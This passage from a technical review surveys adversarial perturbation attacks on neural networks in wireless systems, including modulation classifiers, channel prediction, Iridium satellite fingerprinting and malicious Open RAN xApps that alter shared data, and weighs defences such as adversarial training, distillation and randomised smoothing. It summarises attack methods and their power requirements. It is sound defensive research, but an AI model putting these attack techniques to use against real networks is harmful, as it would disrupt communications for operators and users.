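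These perturbations were too fragile to transmit because they only just crossed the classifier's boundary, and a little channel noise could push the signal back. Xie and colleagues stopped the search after 10 rounds and made the resulting perturbation ten times larger. The new perturbation was less closely fitted to one specific signal and had about a tenth of the signal's power. In simulations with channel noise, it reduced accuracy to about 15 percent. Even with perfect alignment, the attack therefore needed about 10 dB more power to withstand noise than in the ideal case.

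The perturbations also reduced the classifier's accuracy on real radios. At high signal-to-noise ratios, it identified about 80 percent of the clean signals and about 15 percent of the perturbed ones. Xie and colleagues do not report the distance between the radios. They expect the intended receiver to be unaffected because the perturbation is small, but they did not measure bit errors.

Their procedure also gave the perturbation an advantage it would not have against a real eavesdropper. They joined many short signals into one transmission, then cut the recording back into the original pieces before classifying them. An eavesdropper would not know where each piece begins, and even small timing shifts weaken a perturbation fitted to one signal.

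Restuccia (2022) also used a software-defined radio testbed and concluded that attackers must account for the channel when calculating an attack. FIRNet, a network designed on this principle, confused a classifier by up to 97 percent with little distortion of the waveform.

Fooling one fixed classifier does not ensure lasting concealment, because an eavesdropper can adapt. In *Circumventing the Defense against Modulation Classification Attacks*, Hoque and Rahbari (2023) built a classifier for signals whose transmitter deliberately disguises the modulation. In simulations and over-the-air tests, it identified 85 to 99 percent of signals correctly at signal-to-noise ratios of 0 dB and above. It also distinguished disguised symbols from ordinary ones with 95 percent accuracy.

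### Satellite fingerprinting, tested through a cable

*SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on SatIQ, a system that authenticates Iridium satellites by radio fingerprinting. SatIQ converts the header of each message into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from a stored example of the same transmitter. If the distance is too large, it rejects the message. The attacker tries to make SatIQ reject genuine messages.

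The researchers knew SatIQ's weights and used gradient descent to design a jamming signal that increased this distance for up to 100 messages at once. They filtered the signal to a realistic bandwidth, rotated its phase at random, and added it by computer to recorded messages they had not used in the design. Half of the messages failed at attacker-to-victim power ratios of about −40 to −30 dB. In earlier work that used a different method, Gaussian noise needed a ratio of −2.7 dB to do the same, roughly 500 to 5,000 times the power.

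Knowing the phase hardly helped the attacker. As with FIRE, this is because a change in almost any direction can move SatIQ's fingerprint further from the stored example. SatIQ also relies on tiny irregularities in the waveform, which a very weak signal can mask. The effect of timing is less clear. Some of the jamming signals had bursts at the transitions between symbols, where the researchers think the fingerprint information lies. They assume that an attacker can only roughly match the start of a message, but they describe no test with random delays.

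The study used two radios connected by cable through a channel emulator, a device that imitates reflections and fading. This hardware mattered most for a different attack, in which the attacker replays a satellite's message and tries to remove the traces of the attacker's own transmitter. A generator network altered each message before it passed through the radios. The researchers measured success by the equal error rate, which is SatIQ's error rate when it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects messages equally often. A rate of 50 percent would mean guessing. The generator raised the rate from 26 to 40 percent on a channel with a direct path, but the rate stayed at about 26 percent on a channel with strong reflections and no direct path.

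### The experiments compared

Of the tests below, only RAFA and the attack by Chang and colleagues used a separate transmitter with no reported common clock and also gave figures for the damage. The satellite jamming test showed by far the largest advantage over noise, but it is also the only test in which a computer added the perturbation. A dash marks a value that the paper, or in Sultana's case the abstract, does not report.

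| Study and target | Who transmitted | Synchronisation | Distance | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Effect | Compared with noise of equal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (RAFA), channel prediction | Separate radio | None | Within a 10 by 7 m laboratory | −13.3 dB | Prediction quality fell by 4.06 dB | About twice the drop in dB |
| Sandler and colleagues, modulation classifier | Legitimate transmitter | Automatic | 1.2 to 4.9 m | −14 dB in the decoding test | Accuracy fell; values only charted | Noise had little effect |
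| Sandler and colleagues, modulation classifier | Separate radio | Shared clock, random start | 1.2 m | — | Moderately weaker than from the same radio; values only charted | — |
| Chang and colleagues, learned image link | Separate radio | None | Within a 10 by 8 m indoor space | −20 to −10 dB | Image quality fell by up to 8.04 dB | More damage; values only charted |
| Sultana, modulation classifiers | Separate attacker | — | — | — | Significant loss of accuracy | — |
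| Xie and colleagues, modulation classifier | Legitimate transmitter | Automatic | — | About −10 dB | Accuracy fell from about 80 to 15 percent | — |
| Smailes and colleagues, satellite fingerprinting | None; jamming added by computer | Random phase, no random delay described | Not applicable | About −40 to −30 dB | Half of genuine messages rejected | Same effect with 27 to 37 dB less power |

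## Attacks through network software, and what is known from deployed networks

A radio attacker has to deal with the channel and unsynchronised clocks because the target model runs inside equipment the attacker cannot reach. Open RAN, an architecture that lets mobile networks run third-party control programs, gives some attackers direct access to a model's input. Programs from different companies run on one controller and read their input from a shared database. A malicious program can change individual values in another program's input there, as researchers do in direct-input experiments. This attack requires access to the operator's software, but no transmitter or synchronisation.

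### The controller and its shared data

Open RAN has a slower controller for decisions that can take more than a second, and a near-real-time controller whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and one second. Third-party programs on the near-real-time controller, called xApps, handle tasks such as assigning phones to cells and dividing capacity among users.

The base station sends measurements to the controller, which stores them in the database. An xApp fetches the latest entries, runs its model and returns a decision for the base station to carry out. xApps can read, write and modify database entries through an interface called the shared data layer.

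The contents of the database depend on how the operator divides the base station's work. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two arrangements. If the unit at the antenna does the lowest-level signal processing, the controller receives only summary figures such as throughput and signal quality. If a unit further back does that processing, the controller can also obtain IQ samples and turn them into spectrograms.

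This attack cannot reach neural receivers, because their input does not come from the shared database. They have to run in the base station itself because they must keep up with 5G symbols that last about 36 microseconds, and the controller's fastest loop takes 10 milliseconds.

### A test with a simulated base station

In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), Sapavath, Kim and colleagues attacked an xApp that identifies interference. The xApp uses ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, to classify a signal from its scalogram, an image of the signal's strength over time and frequency. The three classes are clean signals, signals with a steady interfering tone, and signals with a chirp, a tone that sweeps across the band. The base station responds to a steady tone by changing frequency and to a chirp by choosing a less dense modulation.

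The xApp ran as real software, but the base station, the users and the jammer were simulated in MATLAB. The simulation uploaded each image to a server that served as the shared database. A malicious xApp altered the images there before the legitimate one downloaded them. The malicious xApp had access to the model's weights and used FGSM and 20-step PGD.

Without an attack, the classifier was right on 99.9 percent of the simulated test images. PGD reduced this to zero when it could change each pixel by 4 percent. Under FGSM, a weaker attack, accuracy levelled off at 33 percent even with larger changes. Sapavath and colleagues call this random guessing, but a classifier that gave every image the same label would also be right a third of the time, since the three classes were equally common. On recorded interference with four classes, FGSM reduced accuracy from 98.5 percent to a plateau of 25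 percent, which fits either explanation.

The xApp often mistook other signals for chirps, so the base station changed its modulation when it should have done something else or nothing. With perturbations limited to 5 percent per pixel, the simulated network's average capacity fell, more under PGD than under FGSM, and the number of bits lost per symbol rose. Sapavath and colleagues chart these results without listing the values. Some of the "lost" bits may be ones that the base station no longer tried to send, because a 256-QAM symbol carries eight bits and a 32-QAM symbol only five.

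### The attack on a network with real radios

Chiejina and colleagues, an overlapping team, then built a small LTE/5G network in which the base station, the phone and a jammer each used a software-defined radio. Their xApp only detected whether a jammer was active. If one was, the base station adapted its modulation and coding to the conditions; otherwise, it used the highest data rate it could achieve.

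The team built two versions of the xApp. One classified spectrograms of 128 by 128 pixels, each covering 10 milliseconds of signal, and was right 98 percent of the time. The other used 15 successive readings of signal quality, throughput, block error rate and the modulation setting, 60 numbers in all, and was right 97.9 percent of the time.

The malicious xApp used knowledge of both models to try to make them classify jammed signals as clean. When it could change each input number by up to 0.1, accuracy fell to zero for spectrograms and to 3.7 percent for the summary figures. These accuracies probably exclude clean signals, because an attack that makes everything look clean would still leave clean signals correctly classified. Accuracy on an evenly mixed test set would therefore stay near 50 percent.

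Spectrograms were easier to attack than summary figures, and Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the spectrograms' size. Goodfellow's linear argument supports their explanation, because it implies that the advantage of a shaped perturbation over random changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is 128 for a spectrogram of 16,384 pixels and less than 8 for 60 summary figures.

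To measure the effect on the network, the team sent data from the phone for 180 seconds and switched on the jammer for the second half. Under attack, throughput fell and more blocks arrived with errors, though the paper plots these results without giving averages. FGSM did slightly more damage than the five-step PGD, which Chiejina and colleagues say is because PGD takes longer to compute and so is slower to alter the newest entry in the database.

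A software attacker therefore also has to act on an entry after it is stored and before it is read, or miss that entry. This window is only part of the control loop, which took 546 milliseconds in total with spectrograms and 56 milliseconds with summary figures.

The malicious xApp only stopped the base station from reacting to a jammer, so someone still had to transmit strong interference to damage the radio link. An attacker without a transmitter could instead try to make clean signals look jammed. In this testbed that would probably do little harm, because a base station that adapts to a clean link will choose a high data rate anyway. But in the network that Sapavath and colleagues simulated, a false report of a chirp would slow the link.

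The attacker may not even need an adversarial perturbation. A program with write access could replace the spectrogram of a jammed signal with an old one of a clean signal. This would require no knowledge of the model. A small perturbation is useful mainly if someone checks whether the stored data look genuine, but Chiejina and colleagues found the changes to the spectrogram clearly visible at a limit of 0.03. Neither study compared its perturbations with replaced data or with random changes of the same size.

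### Defensive distillation

Chiejina and colleagues tested a defence called defensive distillation, in which one neural network learns from the probabilities that another assigns to each class. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which can include a temperature $T$:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98 percent at $T = 1$ and 55 percent at $T = 20$.

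The team first trained a "teacher" network at a high temperature. They then trained a "student" with the same structure to match both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the teacher's probabilities had nine times the weight of the labels. The xApp used only the student, so the defence added no computation during operation. The teacher's softer probabilities are meant to help the student generalise, so that small changes in the input affect its output less.

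With perturbations limited to 0.1, the distilled networks correctly classified 96 percent of spectrograms and 98.3 percent of summary figures, and throughput returned to about its level without an attack. Distillation also did better than adversarial training, but the comparison was uneven because the team limited perturbations to 0.02 in adversarial training and then tested the resulting network with perturbations up to five times as large.

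The known weakness of defensive distillation is gradient masking, which also made two neural receivers look robust. In the original method, the student trains at a high temperature and then runs at $T = 1$, which makes its outputs extremely confident. If the scores of two classes differ by 80, the less likely class has a probability of about $10^{-35}$, and rounding can turn the gradient into zero. Carlini and Wagner defeated distilled image classifiers with a stronger attack that uses the scores before the softmax.

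Chiejina and colleagues leave that attack to future work. Their version of distillation may also behave differently, because the paper gives the student's training temperature as 1 in one place and as more than 1 in another. The paper does not state whether the malicious xApp recomputed its perturbations for the distilled networks. If it reused the old ones, the test shows only that those perturbations do not transfer. The results also suggest that the tested attack was too weak, because the distilled network scored 98.3 percent on perturbed summary figures, while the original network scored 97.9 percent on clean ones.

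### What each route requires

| Study | Access that the attacker needs | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (RAFA), over the air | A transmitter nearby, a channel estimate and suitable training data | Quality of channel prediction fell by 4.06 dB |
| Chang and colleagues, over the air | A transmitter nearby and measurements of typical channels | Image quality fell by up to 8.04 dB |
| Sapavath and colleagues, stored data | A program on the controller, write access and the model's weights | Accuracy fell from 99.9 percent to zero; capacity of a simulated network fell |
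| Chiejina and colleagues, stored data | The same, and a jammer for the damage to the network | Accuracy fell from about 98 percent to between zero and 3.7 percent; throughput fell on real radios |

Altering stored data had a much larger effect on the models, as expected when an attacker can set every input number exactly. A malicious xApp could also affect every base station its controller serves, from any distance, whereas a radio attacker has to be near each target. But the attacker has to get the operator to install the malicious program or take over one that is already installed.

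Both teams also assumed that the malicious xApp could write to the data that the other xApp reads. An xApp that only classifies interference has no need to change the measurements. If the controller gave each xApp write access only to its own results, this attack would fail, however vulnerable the model was. Neither team tested a controller with this restriction.

An attacker transmitting by radio would find it hard to make the same changes, particularly to the summary figures. Hiding a jammer requires raising the reported signal quality and lowering the error rate, but transmitting more interference normally does the opposite. Spectrograms are more vulnerable because any signal that reaches the base station's antenna appears in them. Neither study sent a perturbation to the spectrogram classifier by radio.

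### Evidence from commercial networks

Liu, Sandler, Chang and their colleagues all transmitted perturbations to their own equipment, not to a commercial network. The mobile industry's own report on attacks, GSMA's *Mobile Telecommunications Security Landscape* (2026), covers developments during 2025 and does not single out the technique. It lists six areas that need attention: attacks on software, falling technical barriers for attackers, intrusions that prepare later attacks, poor basic security, supply-chain attacks and scams. A malicious xApp would fit under software or supply-chain attacks, but a perturbation sent by radio does not fit clearly under any of the six.

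This is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. Few commercial networks run neural networks on received radio signals, so until recently an attacker would have had few targets.

An attack would also be hard to recognise. A perturbation at a tenth of the signal's power would reduce throughput or cause more block errors, but so would interference from a badly shielded machine, a neighbouring cell or an ordinary jammer. To identify the cause, an engineer would need a recording of the raw signal and evidence that the perturbation misled the model far more than equally strong noise would. An operator that restored service by changing frequency would have little reason to investigate further.

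Even a correct diagnosis might not become public. GSMA runs a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities and a centre where operators share information about threats, so such information can reach other operators without appearing in a public report.

If each attack had a 5 percent chance of being noticed, correctly identified and published, the chance of no public report would be 95 percent after one attack, 60 percent after ten independent attacks, and below 1 percent after a hundred. The absence of reports would then be evidence against frequent attacks but hardly against a few. The 5 percent is only an assumption, and it may be too high for an attack that looks like interference.

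There is also reason to think such attacks really are rare, because an attacker can disrupt a network with an ordinary jammer, a false base station or stolen passwords, none of which requires a model of the victim's neural network.

### Official assessments

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has an advisory council on the security and reliability of communications. The FCC (2026) scheduled the final meeting of the council's latest term for 24 March, and the council's report on the risks of 6G appeared that spring. Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026) lists manipulation of algorithms, biased decisions and system-level failures among the risks the council associates with AI.

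*The Architectural Imperative of 6G*, a post on Palindrome Technologies' company blog, gives the most specific account. It reports that the council rates model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to get past security classifiers, as a high-probability risk, along with tampering with training data and extracting sensitive information from a model's outputs. That definition of evasion covers adversarial perturbations in general, but it does not establish that the council considered a separate radio attacking a receiver.

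Ericsson's *FCC CSRIC Prepares for 6G Security*, written by a participant in the study, summarises the recommendations, which include security standards for AI in critical communications infrastructure, a detailed analysis of threats to 6G, and a "zero trust" design, in which the network checks every access request, even those from inside the network. Zero trust could stop an xApp from rewriting another program's data, but it would do much less against a perturbation sent by radio, because the attacker's signal reaches the antenna without requesting access.

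An earlier report from the council has a similar emphasis. It advises protecting "training data, models, and their parameters" (quoted in Friedman, 2025, *FCC security advisory group recommends best practices for integrating AI*). An adversarial perturbation changes only the model's input, not any of these.

The European standards body ETSI discusses perturbations more directly in *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), which warns that small changes to a series of measurements can make a model classify abnormal behaviour as normal. Such changes could also lead a network to hand phones over to unsuitable cells, worsening service in places the attacker chooses. ETSI suggests more robust training and combining several models as countermeasures. The attacks it describes target monitoring and control data, as in the Open RAN tests, rather than the radio signal.

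The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, likewise concentrates on software. Its threat model has a section on AI and machine-learning systems. A related study by its security group, which Chiejina and colleagues summarise, covers malicious xApps, compromised data pipelines and intruders who alter the database. The two testbed studies therefore carried out a kind of attack that the Alliance had already identified.

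CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, warns that new kinds of jamming, spoofing and evasion attacks may reduce the availability of spectrum, and suggests that companies evaluate whether they can detect them. It lists these attacks under threats that use AI, so the warning is at least as much about the attacker's tools as about weaknesses in the receiver's model.

The security of AI algorithms in mobile networks may remain the manufacturers' responsibility. A draft study by 3GPP (2022) on AI in the radio network included user privacy and data poisoning among its key issues. For 6G, a proposal to 3GPP's security group contains a note that the design and security of AI algorithms are "implementation specific and out of 3GPP scope". The note is not an agreed rule, and a 3GPP draft for the 6G study reserves an area for AI security but does not yet list the key issues. If the group adopts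 the note, each manufacturer will have to decide how to test a neural receiver against adversarial perturbations.

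## Defences that change how the model is trained or evaluated

Manufacturers can make a model less sensitive to perturbations without changing the radio hardware. They can train it on perturbed signals, or have it classify many noisy copies of each input and take the majority answer. Researchers developed both methods mainly for image recognition.

Researchers need to test a defence against an attacker who knows about it. If they compute perturbations for the original model and apply them to the hardened one, they learn only whether those perturbations still work. In an adaptive attack, the attacker recomputes the perturbation for the defended model. Even an adaptive attack can fail against a vulnerable model if the model's gradients don't help the attacker find a perturbation. This is called gradient masking, and Saini and colleagues observed it in the neural receivers they tested.

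### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training chooses weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on recorded signals. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the most damaging version of each signal:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+v,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which the designer usually approximates with FGSM or PGD. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed signals. Because every adjustment changes the model, the designer has to compute new perturbations throughout training, which makes the method slow.

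If adversarial training limits only the perturbation's total power, its inner search can set every input number independently, which an attacker with a single antenna cannot do. Training against perturbations that no radio could deliver uses some of the model's capacity and may reduce accuracy on clean signals. A designer can instead include the radio path in the inner search, averaging over random phases and delays as attackers do. However, an attacker with more antennas or better timing than the designer assumed could then send perturbations that the training didn't cover.

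In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) tested how physical constraints affect attacks on models that recognise a person's activity from changes in Wi-Fi channel estimates. They required the perturbations to vary smoothly over time and frequency and to follow the correlation between antennas, as signals from a real channel tend to do. Averaged over five models and several power levels, the attack's success rate fell from 53.5 to 27.1 percent on one dataset and from 75.4 to 19.3 percent on another. They added the perturbations by computer and have not compared the constraints with real transmissions. Their adversarial training used only a power limit, so it does not show whether training on constrained perturbations works better.

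### FIRE retrained against RAFA

Liu and colleagues accounted for the radio path when they trained FIRE, the network that predicts downlink channels, to resist attacks. For each batch of training channels, they computed five perturbations designed to survive random phases and delays, and trained the network on the perturbed batch. They capped these perturbations at 10 percent of the average channel amplitude, then tested the network against RAFA with perturbations capped at 30 percent.

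| Network and condition | Channel quality | Prediction error, as a share of the channel's power |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 17.79 dB | 1.7 percent |
| Original, under RAFA | 10.16 dB | 9.6 percent |
| Hardened, under RAFA | 14.09 dB | 3.9 percent |

The hardened network recovered about half of the lost decibels, although the perturbations it trained on had much less power than those in the test. Its quality was still slightly below the 15 to 20 dB needed to serve several phones at once. Training took about 125 minutes instead of 5, but a base station would need no extra computation in operation.

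This perturbation limits a plain channel estimate to 10.7 dB. The hardened network also did better than that, so it must have learned to filter out part of the disturbance. Training on ordinary noise might have taught it some of the same filtering, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They also do not report the hardened network's quality without an attack, so it is unknown how much hardening degrades normal service.

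Liu and colleagues appear to have recomputed RAFA's perturbation for the hardened network, since they say that the training made it harder for RAFA to find successful attacks. If so, the attacker knew about the defence but used the same kind of attack as in training. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they transmitted the perturbations in this test or added them to recordings. Chang and colleagues' generator later did more damage than RAFA to a version of FIRE with this defence.

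### Training for several attack strengths

A designer also has to choose how strong the training perturbations should be. Zhang and colleagues studied this choice with the modulation classifier VT-CNN2. They trained on clean and perturbed signals together, using the loss

$$\tilde L = \gamma\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\gamma)\, L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, clean and perturbed signals count equally. FGSM generated the perturbations with step size $\varepsilon$. Values of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 correspond to perturbation-to-signal ratios of roughly −16, −6 and −2 dB, calculated from the relation that Zhang and colleagues give between $\varepsilon$ and power.

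Training only on attacks of strength $\varepsilon = 0.005$ improved accuracy against attacks of similar or somewhat lower strength. Against much weaker attacks, the retrained classifier could do worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained separate classifiers for different strengths. A recurrent network first estimated $\varepsilon$, and the system then passed the signal to the classifier trained for that strength. The estimate, one of four possible values including zero, was correct 72 percent of the time and at most one value away about 97 percent of the time.

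Against the strongest FGSM attack, whose perturbation has more than half of the signal's power, accuracy rose from about 10 percent to about 60 percent. On clean signals with little noise, the two-step system was about 76 percent accurate, which was worse than the original classifier. The loss was larger at signal-to-noise ratios between −10 and 10 dB. One cause is that the estimator mistook 31 percent of clean signals for attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues call the loss negligible compared with the gain, but a receiver would have the loss all the time and the gain only during an attack.

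The two-step system was compared with two alternatives. One was an autoencoder, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification. It reached 50 percent accuracy against the weakest attack and close to 10 percent against stronger ones. The other averaged the outputs of six classifiers, three given the signal over time and three given its frequencies. Under the weakest attack at high signal-to-noise ratios, its accuracy was almost 50 percent, while the two-step system's exceeded 60 percent. Between −10 and 5 dB, the six classifiers did better than the two-step system.

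The abstract describes an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defender. But in the defence experiment, the attacker uses the weights of the original network and the defender retrains afterwards, so the attack was not adaptive. An attacker who knew the whole system could design a perturbation that makes the estimator choose the wrong classifier and also fools that classifier. The experiment did not test such an attack, so the 50-point gain is an upper estimate of the protection.

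Zhang and colleagues also tried a different attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves a signal across the nearest decision boundary. Accuracy under DeepFool improved by only 8 percent after training on FGSM perturbations, but reached 57 percent at high signal-to-noise ratios after training on DeepFool perturbations. The defence worked well mainly when the designer had guessed the attacker's method. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of adversarial training for modulation classifiers.

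### A result that looks too good

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) trained small networks to tell two LoRa devices apart using 32 pairs of I and Q values. At a ratio of −3 dB, FGSM caused a convolutional network to misclassify 98.7 percent of signals. After adversarial training, the network misclassified only 0.3 percent of attacked signals.

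But the hardened network was wrong on 4 percent of clean signals. An attacker who can choose any perturbation up to a limit can also choose none, so the strongest attack should cause at least as many errors as no attack. FGSM caused far fewer, probably because the attacker computes each FGSM perturbation from the signal's correct label. A network trained on many such perturbations can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation itself, so the attack helps it classify the signal. PGD with many steps and random starting points would be a better test.

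Sagduyu and Erpek say that their defence may not work against other types of attack. In some cases it also lowered accuracy on clean signals. When one network handled both device identification and impostor detection, training reduced the attack's success on identification from 90.6 to 6.1 percent, but accuracy on clean signals fell from 94.8 to 89.4 percent.

More recent work tests defences against a wider range of attacks. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's answer, to remove harmful information from perturbed signals before fine-tuning a classifier on them. At the strongest setting, accuracy was about 25 percent higher than the original classifier's under FGSM, 51 percent under a repeated version of FGSM and 34 percent under PGD. Fine-tuning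 on PGD perturbations gave the best average accuracy over four attacks, which supports using a strong attack in training.

Hardening may matter more if operators adopt wireless foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn one representation of radio signals and use it for many tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) warns that one perturbation could affect several applications, and it names adversarial training as one direction for future work.

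### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against an attack that the designer did not try. Randomised smoothing does, up to a certain perturbation size. The receiver makes many copies of an input $x$, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

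Here $f$ is the original classifier and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input number. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. A perturbation of length $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. Only the noise along the direction of the shift matters, and in that direction it follows a bell curve of width $\sigma$. The shift can lower the winner's share to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and raise the runner-up's to no more than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. These two limits meet at the certified radius

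$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

No perturbation shorter than $R$ can change the majority answer, whatever its phase, delay or channel, and even if the attacker knows about the defence. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong.

A receiver must estimate the two probabilities from a limited number of votes. The formula in *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, therefore uses a lower confidence bound for the winner's probability and an upper bound for the runner-up's. Certifying a large radius takes many votes. *RRISE* (2026) reports that researchers have used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and that certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 hours on graphics processors.

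Classifying 100,000 copies of every 128-sample window in real time, for a radio that receives a million samples per second, would require almost 800 million runs of the network per second. An operator could certify recorded signals in advance and use fewer votes in operation, but the certificates would then apply only to those recordings. *RRISE* tries to reduce the computation by training a second network to predict the vote shares, then adds a calibration step that makes the resulting radii valid with high probability.

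### How small the certified perturbation is

Suppose a modulation classifier reads 128 complex samples with an average power of 1, and the defender adds noise 10 dB below the signal. Each complex sample then receives noise with a power of 0.1, or 0.05 for each of its two real numbers, so $\sigma = \sqrt{0.05} = 0.224$. If the winning label has 90 percent of the votes and the runner-up 10 percent, the values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.282 and −1.282, and

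$$R = \frac{0.224}{2}\,(1.282+1.282) = 0.287$$

The perturbation's energy, its length squared, can be at most 0.082. The signal's energy is 128, so the certified perturbation-to-signal ratio is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{0.082}{128} \approx -32\ \mathrm{dB}$$

A second calculation gives the same result. The defender's noise has to cover every direction, so its power is spread over 256 real numbers, and any single direction gets a 256th of it, or 24 dB less. An attacker can put all the available power into one direction, where the noise is at −34 dB. The vote shares allow a perturbation 1.282 times as long as the noise in that direction, which adds 2 dB and brings the limit to about −32 dB.

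Attacks on radio models generally use much more power:

| Attack | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Power compared with the certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, modulation classifier | −20 dB | 16 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, weakest attack in the defence test | About −16 dB | About 40 times |
| Liu and colleagues (RAFA), channel prediction | −13.3 dB | 73 times |
| Sadeghi and Larsson, universal perturbation | −10 dB | 156 times |

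This certificate would not apply directly to RAFA's target, which predicts a channel instead of choosing a label, but the comparison gives an idea of the gap. The certified limit is set for the worst possible perturbation, so smoothing may in practice resist stronger ones, particularly if they arrive out of alignment.

A larger voting margin helps only a little. With 99.9 percent of the votes for one label and the rest for the runner-up, the limit rises to −24 dB, and confirming such a share with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 unanimous votes. To certify −10 dB with vote shares of 90 and 10 percent, the defender would have to add noise about 12 dB stronger than the signal, which would make most modulations unrecognisable. Longer inputs lower the limit, because the signal's energy grows with their length and the certified radius does not. Applying the method to a single yes-or-no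 decision by Saini and colleagues' neural receivers, which read 3,584 complex values, would give a limit of −46 dB at the original noise level with vote shares of 90 and 10 percent.

Another obstacle, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a defender cannot easily put a meaningful bound on the attacker's perturbation. An attacker willing to risk detection can transmit with more power.

### Smoothing a modulation classifier

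Kim and colleagues chose randomised smoothing because the receiver does not need to know what attack it will face. They first used noise only in training, adding ten noisy copies of each signal to VT-CNN2's training data. With $\sigma$ at 0.001 or 0.005, the retrained classifier was more accurate than the original at every perturbation power they tested. More copies improved robustness further but lengthened training, and larger noise lowered accuracy.

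Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures for the same dataset, noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ is about 16 dB weaker than the signal, while noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ is about 4 dB stronger. Kim and colleagues think the small amounts of noise helped partly because the network has more parameters than the dataset has training signals, so any added variety is useful. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with adversarial perturbations. Kim and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations after retraining, so this part of the experiment may not have tested the defence against an adaptive attacker.

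They then added voting, in which the classifier labels 20 noisy copies of each received signal, with $\sigma = 0.001$. It gives an answer only if a statistical test shows with 95 percent confidence that the leading label is more likely than the runner-up. In one example, an attacker had perturbed a 64-QAM signal so that the classifier misclassified it as 16-QAM. The vote was 14 to 6 for the correct label. Two equally likely labels would produce a split at least that uneven 11.5 percent of the time, so the classifier gave no answer. It would have answered with 15 votes for the leading label. In another example, the attacker had made a 64-QAM signal look like 8PSK, and all 20 copies received the correct label.

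Kim and colleagues call the second result certified, but the test only confirms which label would win if the receiver took many more votes. It does not give a radius, and they report none. Twenty unanimous votes show with 95 percent confidence that the winner's true share is at least 86 percent. This gives a radius of 1.08 times $\sigma$, which for this dataset limits the attacker to about −39 dB relative to the signal, or less than an eight-thousandth of its power. Two examples are also too few to show how often the classifier would recover the right answer or decline to give one.

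*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) recommends that researchers report the certified radius relative to the signal's strength and state where they add the noise. Both details matter for radio too. If a receiver adds noise to a spectrogram, the certificate covers changes to the spectrogram, but someone still has to work out which radio signals could cause those changes.

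### Both defences under a strong attack

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested both methods on Wi-Fi sensing models with perturbations at −10 dB. They had trained the defended models for −20 dB, a tenth of that power. The attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 200 steps and ten restarts. The figures are averages over five models:

| Task and dataset | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
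|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, laboratory | Adversarial training | 95.2 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Activity, laboratory | Smoothing | 93.7 percent | 28.6 percent |
| Activity, homes and offices | Adversarial training | 84.4 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Activity, homes and offices | Smoothing | 77.8 percent | 22.5 percent |
| Identity, laboratory | Adversarial training | 95.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Identity, laboratory | Smoothing | 96.5 percent | 97.8 percent |

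Neither defence protected activity recognition well. The results are averages across models that differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points in the laboratory data.

The attacker had a harder task against identification, which may be why identification seems almost immune. The attacker had to make the model name a particular wrong person, while for activities any wrong answer counted as a success. Accuracy is also higher under attack than without one, so the two columns probably count errors differently.

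For activity recognition in the laboratory, the smoothed models had a certified accuracy of 82.1 percent but were right only 28.6 percent of the time under attack, because the certificates cover much smaller perturbations than the attack used. The mean certified radius was 0.59 for an input of 85,500 numbers. If those numbers have a variance of 1, as they would after the normalisation that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe, the certified perturbation-to-signal power ratio is about −54 dB, and the attack had more than 20,000 times that power.

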